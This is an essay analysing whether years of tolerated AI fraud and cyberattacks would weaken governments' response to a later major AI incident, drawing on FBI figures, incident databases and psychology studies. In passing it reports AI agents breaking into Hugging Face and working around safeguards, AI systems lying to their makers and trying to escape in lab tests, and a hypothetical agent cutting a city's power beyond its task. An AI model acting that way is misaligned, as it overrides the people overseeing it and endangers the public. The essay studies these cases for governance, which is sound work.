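# Do Tolerated AI Harms Weaken the Response to a Later Major AI Incident?

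## What the claim says and how it could be tested

People who work on AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should control artificial intelligence, have put a good deal of hope in a "warning shot", an event short of catastrophe that reveals a larger danger and could prompt preventive action. Some of them doubt that it would work, arguing that by the time a dramatic accident comes, the public and its institutions will have lived with so many smaller AI harms that they will react weakly. Criminals, for example, already use AI to clone voices, write phishing messages and break into computer networks, often enough that banks, insurers and police forces absorb much of the damage as a routine cost.

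Two imagined histories make that claim exact enough to test. In both, an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, shuts down substations unrelated to its task, and a city of two million loses its electricity for three winter days. Hospital patients die, as do old people in cold flats. In the first history, the country has already had ten years of AI fraud and AI-assisted break-ins. Banks refund most victims, insurers price the losses into their premiums, and newspapers cover only the biggest cases. In the second, AI has done hardly any visible harm before the power cut.

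The claim is true if the government used to AI crime acts later, more narrowly or less firmly than the other government because it has tolerated that crime. If both governments respond equally feebly, something else is the cause and the claim is false.

### Terms and measures

A normalised harm is one that recurs and that people treat as an expected drawback, so a new instance prompts no exceptional action. In October 2026, The Business Times article *‘Should accept some bad things happening’* quoted an unusually open defence of this attitude by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers, and that he would refuse a trade that guaranteed no major hacks and zero scams. Politicians objected at once. Cybernews, in *Sam Altman’s AI harms remark draws fierce backlash*, quoted Senator Bernie Sanders asking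 whether the acceptable bad things included a global financial crisis. But a harm such as AI fraud can still be normalised in a country that denounces it every week, if its institutions do nothing new when the next case arrives.

A handled harm also recurs, but institutions treat it as a failure and respond with new rules, bodies or defences. Air crashes are the standard example. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, credits exhaustive investigation of every crash with keeping fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. Insurers budget for air crashes too, so budgeting for a harm doesn't show whether it is being normalised or handled. That depends on whether the next case changes anything. A bank that only refunds victims of voice-cloning fraud out of a yearly reserve is normalising the fraud. If a regulator responds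 to a run of such cases by making banks delay large first-time transfers, it is handling the fraud. Most countries will do some of both, which makes their histories hard to sort into two groups.

A major AI incident is a sudden event with severe, visible damage in which an AI system plays a material part. The imagined power cut is an example. The break-ins by AI agents during 2026 probably don't qualify, at least in the judgement of Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind. He said they "aren't that major" because the systems are not yet that powerful (*Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'*, The Indian Express, 2026).

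"Weaker" needs a definition as well. An institutional response is whatever governments, regulators, courts and companies do after an event, and four measures capture most of what people mean by its strength:

- Time to the first official act: the days between the event and the first step with practical effect, such as an order to switch a system off. A press conference does not count.
- Scope: whether the measures cover one product, one company, one sector or the development of advanced AI in general.
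- Binding force: anything from a voluntary pledge, through guidance, to a statute with penalties.
- Survival: whether the measures are still in force, and whether anyone still enforces them, after a few years.

A government's response can be strong in one respect and weak in another. It might suspend one vendor's software within a day but never pass a law, or pass a sweeping law after two years and then let it lapse. A single score for strength would hide the differences that the claim is about.

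### Three versions of the claim

R(none) is the response to the power cut in the country without earlier AI harms, and R(normalised) is the response in the country that had got used to them. The strongest version of the claim, the weakening version, is that R(normalised) is smaller than R(none) on at least one of the four measures, with no gain on the others to make up for it. If this is true, the earlier harms did further damage by weakening the response to the power cut.

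A more modest version says only that the response is no stronger than it would have been without the earlier harms, even though the country should have learned something from ten years of AI crime. This no-gain version still undercuts the hope that small accidents will lead to large reforms, but it gives no reason to think that they made matters worse. Writers on the subject switch between the weakening claim ("people will have stopped caring") and the no-gain claim ("people never started caring").

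In the misdirection version, the response may be fast, broad, binding and durable, but aimed at the wrong thing. After years of AI crime, the government knows how to deal with criminals, so it hunts for a gang, raises sentences and buys better network defences, while the companies keep building the kind of agents that shut down the substations. *Will there be warning shots?* describes a similar case in which a terrorist uses AI to make a bioweapon and the AI companies conclude that they must quickly build a better AI for pandemic defence. It also cites the forceful US response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, which included toppling the largely unrelated government of Iraq.

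The answer also depends on the baseline. No government can now choose a history without AI harms, but it can still choose to handle them. The most useful comparison in practice is therefore between R(normalised) and R(handled), the response of a country that met the same crimes with new rules and institutions. R(normalised) could fall well short of R(handled) and still match or exceed R(none). Evidence that handling harms strengthens the later response is therefore not, by itself, evidence that tolerating them weakens it compared with having had no harms.

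### Standing in for the missing history

Nobody can observe how a country would have responded to the power cut if its past had been different. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. On Hassabis's reading, the major AI incidents have not happened yet, so even actual responses are mostly missing and researchers have to use substitutes.

An experiment could simulate the two histories with news reports. Researchers would randomly assign half of a sample to read a set full of tolerated AI fraud and the other half to read a set without it, then show everyone the same report of a power cut. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which respondents rated policies whose features varied at random. Even the less popular forms of AI regulation scored above 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. The survey also found that people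 who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more. The proposed experiment could test whether tolerated fraud lowers the perceived risk, and whether support for regulation falls with it. But ten minutes of reading is a poor substitute for ten years of experience. Rating a policy also takes almost no effort, whereas a ministry has to find lawyers, money and votes to put one into effect.

Surveys of officials come closer to capturing the views of the people who would have to act. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed American local officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Repeated surveys like this could track whether officials become more or less alarmed as incidents accumulate, though they would measure officials' opinions and not the orders they give.

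Matched-case studies compare real decisions made in two places that suffered a similar event after different histories. For example, after fallout from Chernobyl reached both Italy and France in 1986, Italy gave up nuclear power within a few years, while France kept it. But France already drew most of its electricity from reactors, so its mild response may be due more to dependence than to any habit of tolerating risk. Real pairs nearly always differ in several such ways.

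The remaining substitute is a sequence of similar events in one place, such as a country's successive oil spills or data breaches. If toleration weakens responses, the fifth event should draw a weaker response than the first, other things being equal, which they rarely are. The fifth response may be small because the earlier ones worked and left little to do, not because people stopped caring. Other conditions may also have changed. For example, *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that the degradation of the information environment makes societies worse at hearing warnings, which could happen with or without earlier AI harms. Each substitute has a different weakness, so a result that appeared in all of them would deserve far more trust than a striking result in one.

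### The debate over warning shots

The claim comes from an argument among people who already think advanced AI could be catastrophic. Many of them expected that smaller disasters would persuade others, reasoning that regulation "is written in blood". Elmore (2025), who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, disputes this in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, arguing that the default outcome of a smaller AI disaster is "confusion, misattribution, or normalizing the tragedy".

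Elmore's example is an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has decided that this would minimise costs and suffering. The news emerges one hospital at a time. The first explanation to get national coverage is a power outage, another hospital blames a firmware update, and a relative suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on, and when a similar story breaks later, people worry less because they have heard it before. This reduced worry illustrates the weakening version of the claim, and the wrong explanations illustrate misdirection. Elmore proposes teaching people beforehand what such an event would mean. In her account, a warning shot works when it confirms a danger sign people already know about, they can recognise it quickly, and it points to a next step.

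*Will there be warning shots?* mostly argues that early warning signs do not strengthen the later response. AI systems have lied to their makers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the response has been "a collective shrug", partly because each sign appeared in its least worrying form. The next attempt then no longer seems new. The paper calls this pattern the Lemoine effect.

Some events in 2026 do not fit the claim. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and OpenAI called the break-in a warning shot for itself and "for the world". The Indian Express, in *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, observed that people first discussed such behaviour as agents finding ways around safeguards, but many came to see it as evidence that capable systems may be hard to control. By September, the heads of three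 rival companies were calling for slower development. It is debatable whether the incidents justify the view that capable systems may be hard to control, but a series of them made people more alarmed.

### Eight criteria, and which of them history can touch

One framework from the 2026 debate, designed for grading events, sets eight criteria that a warning shot must meet to lead to effective action. The last column, which is the relevant one here, shows how earlier tolerated harms could affect each criterion.

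| Criterion | What it requires | Possible effect of earlier tolerated harms |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event happens at all | Little effect on the response |
| Timely | It comes while prevention is still possible | Little effect on the response |
| Visceral | It makes an impression | Some dulling |
| Sudden | People share a single moment of shock | Lower, if harms grow step by step |
| Unexpected | It falls outside what people thought plausible | Lower |
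| Attribution | People see AI as a cause | Higher or lower |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Higher or lower |
| Response availability | A legitimate policy is ready, with advocates | Higher if institutions handled the harms, lower if they did not |

How visceral an incident feels depends mostly on the incident itself, so a decade of phishing will not make a hospital losing power feel ordinary. The 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid cut off about 230,000 people for a few hours but made little impression abroad outside the security community. The 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack never touched the pipeline's control systems, yet it led to petrol queues and a White House response.

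Earlier harms are more likely to reduce an incident's suddenness and surprise, so the claim looks strongest there. If attacks on utilities grow a little worse each year, a three-day blackout may seem like the next step in a series. The effect of reduced surprise is harder to judge. Suppose one minister thought it 10 per cent likely that an AI system could black out a city, and another, after years of AI break-ins, thought it 80 per cent likely. After the blackout, both are close to certain. The first has moved by about 90 points and the second by about 20, but they now believe the same thing. If ministers act on what they believe, the earlier harms have not weakened the response and may have led to some preparation, but if they act on how much their beliefs changed, the earlier harms have weakened it a great deal. Much of the disagreement over the weakening version is about which of these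 drives ministers' decisions.

Earlier AI harms could make a later incident easier or harder to attribute. The United States faced a small version of this problem in November 2026, when a Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flights and failures at banks came within days of one another. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reported that officials had found no sign of coordination or malice. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, also ruled out a cyberattack, but he told a television audience that AI was the likely cause, citing an unnamed person in the technology industry (Hindustan Times, *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages*, 2026). Familiarity with AI trouble may make people quick to suspect AI, which would help if they were right, but courts need more than suspicion. *Should AI labs be treated like the owners of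 dangerous animals?* (Hindustan Times) cited Rune Kvist, an insurer of AI firms, on a gap in American law: hacking is a crime of intention, so there may be no crime if no human intended the hack. A country that had handled earlier cases might have closed that gap before a major incident.

The same outages show how backlash can turn into demand for more AI. The Cato Institute, in *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages*, traced some of the failures to hurried patches for software flaws that AI had found, and concluded that defenders need more advanced tools. Whether or not that argument is right about these outages, it gets easier to make with each year of AI crime, as more attackers appear whom only AI seems able to keep up with.

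The framework does not grade response availability, reasonably, because it hardly depends on the particular event. But it does depend on history, which political scientists who study focusing events, sudden disasters that draw the attention of the public and policymakers at the same time, would examine early. A country that has drafted, tested and amended rules for AI crime has officials who know the subject and texts they can extend in a week, which a country that has only paid refunds lacks.

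### The military-threat reply

Some people who share the worry about advanced AI think this argument uses the wrong comparison. In most disasters, they say, politicians could wait for public outcry because their own lives were not clearly at stake, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone. They expect that once politicians realise this, they will treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power, even if they tolerated earlier AI harms. They cite nuclear weapons as a precedent, because governments took them seriously before anyone had detonated one. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament, though they never agreed on the details.

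This reply is partly right. Tolerating burglary does not lead a state to tolerate invasion, and it is not obvious how refunding phishing victims would make a president indifferent to a threat to his own life. For a government that already believes in the danger, the reply is a strong objection to the claim that tolerated harms weaken the later response.

But this argument depends on the words "once they realise". Someone has to decide that the power cut is a threat to the state rather than a crime, and a decade of treating AI harms as crimes could plausibly affect that decision. The nuclear precedent is also less reassuring than it sounds, because governments that understood the bomb's power before the first test set out to build it, and the work of disarmament was never finished. A government that saw the power cut as a military matter might act within hours, with full legal force, and spend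 the money on speeding up its own AI programme.

As of October 2026, President Donald Trump was also still talking about AI the way a government talks about crime. The Business Times reported that he had repeatedly called existing law enforcement agencies, including the Department of Justice, a sufficient safeguard against AI.

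## The AI fraud and cyberattacks that institutions now treat as routine

The FBI, one of the agencies that Trump relies on as a safeguard, has started to count AI crime. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. IC3's report for 2025 was the first to give a figure for losses to AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). One year of data can't yet show whether AI fraud is growing or whether officials respond to it less than they used to, but it gives some idea of how common the fraud is.

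### What the FBI counted

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints classed as "AI Related", about 61 a day, with losses of $893 million. IC3 received just over a million complaints in all, and the FBI put total losses at $20.877 billion. AI cases made up about 2 per cent of the complaints and 4 per cent of the losses.

The mean loss in an AI complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the $20,699 for complaints in general, mostly because a larger share of AI complaints involve investment scams. These scams are expensive with or without AI, at about $118,500 per complaint, and they make up 19 per cent of AI complaints but only 7 per cent of all complaints. If every AI complaint had cost the usual amount for its type (investment scam or anything else), the mean would still have been about $33,600. On these figures, AI adds at most a modest amount to the loss from a typical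 fraud.

The FBI applies its AI label loosely, to any case where the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The label can include a romance scam whose victim wrongly suspects that a chatbot wrote the messages, and it leaves out a phone scam whose victim never realises that the voice was cloned. The FBI thinks that victims often fail to notice AI, and cites the gap between the $632 million lost to investment scams with a reported AI connection and the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams overall. This is weak evidence, because the gap would be the same if most of those scammers had not used AI.

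Many victims also never complain to the FBI. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated that online scams and crimes actually cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the group probably applied the same multiplier to each. This multiplier would correct for unreported losses, but the AI estimate would still depend on which complainants happened to mention AI.

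The figures also contain little information about break-ins. Only 60 of the AI complaints concerned data breaches, and 16 concerned ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Reported losses in the AI ransomware cases were zero, but the FBI leaves lost business and repair costs out of its ransomware figures, and some victims don't report their losses.

Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, a government body set up in 2023, publishes combined losses to all scams, whether or not they involved AI. These losses fell from about A$3.1 billion in 2022 to about A$2.0 billion in 2024, while voice cloning and fluent chatbots became cheap and widely available. Over the same period, American losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion to $16.6 billion. The two countries collect their figures differently, so the comparison is rough, but it is some evidence that fraud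 doesn't have to rise as AI spreads.

### Espionage and the theft of Mexican records

Complaint statistics miss attacks in which an AI system does much of the work of breaking into a network, the kind that matters most for the imagined power cut. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned affected organisations and informed the authorities. A committee of the US House of Representatives asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, and held a hearing in December.

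By the measures set out earlier, this response was fairly quick but had almost no binding force, since a hearing doesn't require anyone to change anything. The mild response may have more to do with how states treat espionage than with how they treat AI, so it would be rash to blame it on years of AI crime. Governments have put up with a good deal of spying by rivals since long before AI, and the legal thresholds for treating an intrusion as an attack are high.

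In February 2026 the Israeli firm Gambit Security said that an unidentified attacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies, starting in December 2025. Most of the victims were ordinary citizens. According to the firm, the stolen data included voter records, civil registry files and material relating to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so those records cannot each belong to a different living person, but even a fraction of them would expose a large part of the adult population to identity fraud for years.

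Officials largely denied the breaches. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state government of Jalisco said its own systems had not been breached. These denials are hard to classify as toleration, because an agency that tolerates a breach accepts that it happened and decides it can live with the consequences. Denial and toleration look much the same from the outside, which is one reason to be careful about inferring attitudes from inaction.

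### Can a harm's phase show whether people tolerate it?

A more systematic approach borrows from public health. Doctors call a disease endemic when it persists in a population at a roughly steady level, as opposed to an epidemic that surges and fades. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, proposed sorting types of AI incident into six phases on the same principle:

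| Phase | Pattern of incidents |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has yet recorded one |
| Rare occurrence | Sporadic, with no sustained growth |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Growing faster than use of the technology |
| Endemic and unmitigated | Steady at a high level, with no effective controls |
| Endemic and mitigated | Continuing, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
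| Rare and mitigated | Infrequent and mild, with working controls |

Abraham and colleagues describe an "endemic and unmitigated" phase, in which the harm has become a routine feature of the system. This sounds very like a normalised harm. Their main example is deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Criminals use them for fraud, among other things.

The data are 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from media reports. A rise in the raw count could reflect more harm, more use of the tools or more press interest, so the researchers tried to separate these. They corrected for reporting delays, then fitted a regression that predicts each month's incidents from the popularity of deepfake software and the volume of Google searches for deepfakes. Because nobody records how often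 people make deepfakes, the researchers measured the software's popularity by the stars on eight projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and gave older stars less weight. They used the variation that the regression could not explain as their estimate of excess risk, and ran an algorithm to look for dates when the average excess risk changed.

Abraham and colleagues found that risk shifted to a higher level in March 2022, after five years at a low level, and stayed there for all 43 remaining months. They call this later period endemic and unmitigated. The shift still appears when they vary the model's main settings.

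The label is much less certain than the break. The higher level is only 0.43 standard deviations above the average, far below the two standard deviations that would have counted as an outbreak. The researchers' full six-phase rules classified the same 43 months as endemic and mitigated, because the level was moderate and drifting downwards. They chose "unmitigated" because no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. That may well be the right judgement, but the researchers based it on what they knew of the response, and the model does not show whether institutions have handled deepfakes.

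The method also relies on media reports, which can give a different picture from official records. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision, which gave Abraham and colleagues a reliable record to check the method against. They sorted 85 months of media-reported incidents into phases, did the same with the official collision records, and found that the two agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They therefore treat the model as an aid to a panel of experts, who would know things about an industry that press reports leave out.

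Even a reliable phase would only measure how much harm persists, and harm can persist even when institutions try to stop it. TikTok's policy change in August 2020 was followed by a large fall of 1.78 standard deviations in estimated deepfake risk. Later, more ambitious measures, such as the EU's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety that governments signed in 2023, had no detectable effect or coincided with a rise. Whatever effect the AI Act had on deepfakes, the years governments spent negotiating it show that they still cared about AI harms.

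Abraham and colleagues attribute the failure to control deepfakes to the lack of anyone for regulators to contact. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company immediately suspended its autonomous fleet and regulators in several states opened investigations. Only a few companies ran such fleets, and they were identifiable and held government permits, whereas anonymous users had copied deepfake software thousands of times before any regulator took an interest. The imagined power cut is closer to the Uber crash in this respect, because an agent running on a large company's servers has an operator whom a regulator can order to switch it off, even if officials have never done much about deepfakes.

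### What followed 1,060 incidents

Instead of inferring the response from the level of harm, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, looked at the responses directly. They took 1,060 incidents recorded before December 2024 in the AIAAIC repository, another public collection that draws heavily on news reports, and checked which of ten actions had followed each one. These are the results for the actions that bear on toleration:

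| What followed the incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A public statement by whoever caused the harm | 541 | 51% |
| An investigation | 357 | 34% |
| A penalty, such as a fine or criminal charge | 114 | 11% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| A change in law or policy | 79 | 7.45% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |

On a quick reading this supports the claim, since statements are common and reforms are rare. The figure of 79 overstates how often governments acted, because Xiao and colleagues counted companies' internal policies along with legislation. They put a Dutch-language version of TikTok's privacy policy in the same category as an amendment to Taiwan's criminal code against deepfakes. Governments took part in 54 of the 79 changes (about 5 per cent of all incidents), and AI companies took part in 29.

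The number is also less precise than its two decimal places imply. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, did most of the sorting, and it agreed with human coders on 87 per cent of the actions in a test sample. The category is so small that if the model wrongly found a change in law or policy in just 3 per cent of the incidents that had none, about 30 of the 79 would be false. It could also have missed some real ones.

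A bigger difficulty is knowing how often incidents should be expected to lead to reform. Later incidents may lead to few new laws because the earlier response worked, as with successive oil spills. Taiwan, for example, does not need to amend its criminal code again for every new deepfake. To distinguish success from lost interest, researchers would have to follow one type of harm over time and check whether the twentieth case still led to investigations and penalties under the rules adopted after the first few. Xiao and colleagues pooled many kinds of incidents, from racist photo filters to car crashes, so their results show that reform is uncommon but not that repetition makes it less common.

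*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Richards and colleagues expected a known, identifiable culprit to make accountability more likely, but often it did not. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and used the system drew few or no formal responses. The strongest demand for a response and for new laws seemed to come from incidents with no known developer or operator, mostly deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues classify this harm as endemic and unmitigated, so the demand for action does not fit the idea that such harms are simply tolerated.

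Only 48 of the 962 incidents (5 per cent) had a tagged response, compared with the 51 per cent that had a public statement in the other study. The gap is largely due to different definitions. The AI Incident Database defines a response as a public acknowledgement of the incident by an entity allegedly responsible for the system, and its editors began tagging responses only in 2023. Neither rate measures what governments did.

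Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users do. An organisation might get a formal investigation, for example, where an individual would get a blog post. If the same holds for fraud, most of the victims in the FBI's figures can expect the less substantial response, because they are private individuals who lost their own savings.

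### Handled as fraud, tolerated as AI

Several governments have tried to prevent fraud as well as compensate its victims. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, which gives banks a reason to stop criminals from opening accounts. Australia's parliament went further in February 2025 with a law under which banks, telephone companies and digital platforms can face fines of around A$50 million for failing to take reasonable steps against scams. The law came too late to explain the fall in Australian losses up to 2024, though the National Anti-Scam Centre may have contributed to that fall.

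American efforts rely more on the police. An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen money before it moves on, and in 2025 it froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in the 3,900 cases it took up. Another FBI operation contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams, 78 per cent of whom did not know they were being cheated. Joint operations with Indian police led to about 175 arrests, and a new strike force is investigating scam compounds in South-East Asia. These programmes show that institutions are not as indifferent as the claim assumes, but they are small relative to the problem. The 3,900 freezing cases amount to about 0.4 per cent of the year's complaints, and total reported losses rose by 26 per cent.

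By the definition used here, online fraud is a handled harm in Britain and Australia and a partly handled one in the United States. But British banks owe the same refund whether the fraudster cloned a voice or faked one without AI, and the FBI's freezing team would treat the two cases alike. This is reasonable because the victim's loss is the same and proving that a voice was synthetic would waste time. It also means a country can gain a lot of experience with AI fraud without anyone asking what the makers of voice-cloning software should be required to do.

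In 2026, the FBI warned of AI-generated videos in which a fake senior FBI official sent scam victims to a fake version of the IC3 website to cheat them again. It advised people to type the web address by hand and to check videos for distorted hands and inaccurate shadows, but acknowledged that AI-generated content is now often difficult to identify. The advice is sensible, but it leaves victims to detect the AI themselves. If being impersonated did not prompt the FBI to do more than issue a warning, another routine voice-cloning case is unlikely to.

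Institutions therefore tolerate the use of AI in fraud, but mostly not the fraud itself. Sexual deepfakes are an exception, because they have led to laws aimed at the synthetic images themselves. Cyberattacks are harder to judge. The espionage campaign led to a hearing, while the Mexican breach was met with denials, but two cases within a few months cannot show that institutions are coming to treat such attacks as routine, and the incidents involving AI agents later in 2026 drew a much louder reaction.

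## How repeated harms and repeated alarms change people's judgement of the next one

Years of tolerated AI crime can weaken the response to a power cut only if the crime changes the people who respond. The usual suggestion is habituation, in which people react less to something as they meet it repeatedly. But repetition can also cause sensitisation, in which they react more. Most people stop noticing a ticking clock, but a neighbour's barking dog tends to get more annoying over time. Psychologists have looked for both effects in reactions to death tolls, corporate scandals, hate speech, weather and near-accidents. None of these is an AI incident, so applying the results to the power cut involves some guesswork.

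### Large numbers within one decision

Psychophysical numbing is the tendency to feel each further death less as the total rises. The idea comes from research on the senses, where a candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room and none in sunlight. Psychologists model the felt size of a loss of n lives as

v(n) = n^b, with b between 0 and 1.

One model treats how bad a death toll feels as proportional to the number of deaths raised to a power, b. If b were 1, 2,000 deaths would feel twice as bad as 1,000. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, cite an estimate of 0.32 from experiments in which people judged the size of wars by their death tolls. At 0.32, 2,000 deaths would feel only about 25% worse than 1,000. (The paper's own example, a war with nine times the deaths that seems three times as great, implies an exponent of 0.5.)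 The estimate also depended heavily on wording. When the experimenters gave the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, it rose to 0.99, which means the wars' perceived size grew almost in proportion to the deaths.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether people value a life-saving measure less when more lives are at risk overall.

| Participants | What stayed fixed | What varied | Result |
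|---|---|---|---|
| 54 students | Clean water that would save 4,500 refugees | A camp of 11,000 or 250,000 people | Mean preference over a rival programme of 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one, on a scale from −6 to 6 |
| 162 students | A plane whose water system could keep about 1,500 refugees alive each day | The same two camp sizes | Rated benefit of 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones; 93% would send the plane to small camps and 59% to large ones |
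| 165 students | A grant of $10 million for a treatment | A disease that killed 15,000, 160,000 or 290,000 people a year | 65% required the treatment to save more lives when the disease was bigger |

The effect in the second experiment is very large, roughly 1.1 standard deviations when calculated from the reported test statistic. It remains after excluding people who wrongly thought the plane would save more lives in the smaller camp. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, describes the pattern as "profound incoherence", because people vigorously protect a life when it is the only one in danger but value the same life less when it is one of many. The pattern isn't fixed, however: in a further task, the students in the third experiment saw how many lives each treatment would save, with the treatments side by side, and only about 16 per cent ranked them by the proportion of victims saved, while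 more than 60 per cent ranked them by the number saved.

These findings concern numbers within one decision. Applying them to successive events requires the extra assumption that people add each new loss to a running total. Suppose AI incidents had already killed 9,000 people when a power cut killed another 1,000. If people judged the power cut as a separate event, it would add 9.1 to v. If they kept a running total, it would raise v from 18.4 to 19.1, about a fourteenth as much. The experiments don't show which of these people would do. Even on a running total, AI fraud would add little, because it mostly takes money rather than lives.

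Numbing may better explain why people tolerate the fraud itself. A rule that would save Americans $10 million a year looks small next to the $893 million in AI-related losses that the FBI counted for 2025. The same rule would have looked excellent when losses were $20 million. This could make modest reforms harder to win support for as the problem grows, but that is a different problem from a weak response to a blackout.

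One explanation of numbing, set out in an article from the British Academy, is that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most deadly events kill few people, so differences between small tolls stand out and differences between large ones don't. A country unused to mass deaths, such as the United Kingdom, should therefore find a medium-sized disaster very shocking. This gives only limited support to the claim that tolerated AI harms weaken the response to a later major incident, because on this model the effect depends on how many people the earlier harms killed. After ten years of AI incidents that killed hardly anyone, a power cut that killed several hundred would still seem very large, whereas ten years of incidents that each killed fifty would be more likely to dull the reaction.

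### Hearing about the same wrongdoing again

More direct evidence comes from *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022), which reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants. They rated wrongdoings ranging from business misconduct to sharing fake news. People judged a wrongdoing less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had already read the same description of it. Repetition reduced their negative feelings, and people with weaker negative feelings judged less harshly. In two of the experiments, on corporate misconduct, the difference was about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

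Those participants read the descriptions minutes apart, without distractions. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron tested whether the effect holds in ordinary life by texting news headlines to 607 Americans for 15 days. Each participant saw eight false headlines about corporate wrongdoing between two and sixteen times, mixed with true ones, and then rated how unethical the conduct was in those eight and in eight new ones. Repeated headlines averaged 79.40 out of 100 and new ones 80.85, a standardised effect of 0.12, which is about half of what Effron had found in the laboratory.

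This effect is real but small, and it levels off. Pillai and colleagues estimated that unethicality ratings fall by 0.80 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of views, so sixteen views lower the rating by about 2.2 points compared with a single view. If the curve continued through ten years of daily exposure, far beyond anything they measured, the drop would still be less than 7 points. Someone who would have rated the cause of the power cut at 95 would then rate it at 88, and would presumably still want something done about it.

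Repetition also made the headlines more believable, raising their average truth rating from 47 to 51 out of 100. This somewhat supports the earlier suggestion that familiarity with AI problems makes people quicker to suspect AI, even if it also makes them slightly less outraged.

The main difficulty in applying these results is that the experimenters repeated identical reports of one wrongdoing. AI fraud involves many different cases with different victims, and the power cut would be a far worse event of a different kind. Pillai and colleagues expect the effect to hold for different descriptions of the same wrongdoing, but they had not tested this. Even if they are right, voice cloning and a power cut differ much more than two descriptions of the same wrongdoing do.

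### Less shock, more support for action

Research on hate speech is closer to a stream of different cases, since people meet many insults from many sources. Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018) ran three studies in Poland for *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* and concluded that frequent exposure makes people less sensitive to hate speech and more prejudiced against its targets. Two were surveys, of 1,007 and 682 people, which can't establish that the exposure came first. The other was an experiment in which 39 undergraduates read hateful comments and 36 read harmless ones, according to The Journalist's Resource (2017). Those who read the hateful comments then found such comments less offensive and showed more prejudice than the other group.

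With so few students, a standard test would miss any difference smaller than about 0.46 standard deviations. Small experiments that find an effect therefore tend to overstate it, and the true effect is probably smaller than the one these students showed. In the adult survey, after controlling for desensitisation, the researchers found that people who encountered hate speech more often were less prejudiced. They could not explain this result.

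Desensitisation may spread beyond the thing repeated. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms* reports a brain-imaging experiment in which about 15 minutes of hate speech reduced activity in a region that people use to think about other minds. The reduction appeared when participants considered someone else's pain, whether that person was Polish or Arab. If repeated insults can dull responses to physical pain, repeated fraud might also dull responses to blackouts. But a change in one brain region soon after exposure is weak evidence of a change in what people demand of a government.

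Desensitization may not affect everyone. PsyPost's *When reclaiming derogatory language goes wrong* reports that hearing slurs that gay people had reclaimed made some listeners less sensitive to ordinary hate speech, but the effect was not statistically significant among liberals. The researchers ran their follow-up experiment on 242 people, all conservatives.

The most useful study for this question measured support for action as well as feelings. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (2025), Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues showed 2,622 people in Germany and the United States eight invented social media posts each. Participants rated how hateful each post was and chose what should happen to it. They rated the later posts as less hateful than the first, which is consistent with habituation, but they also became more likely to want the posts deleted.

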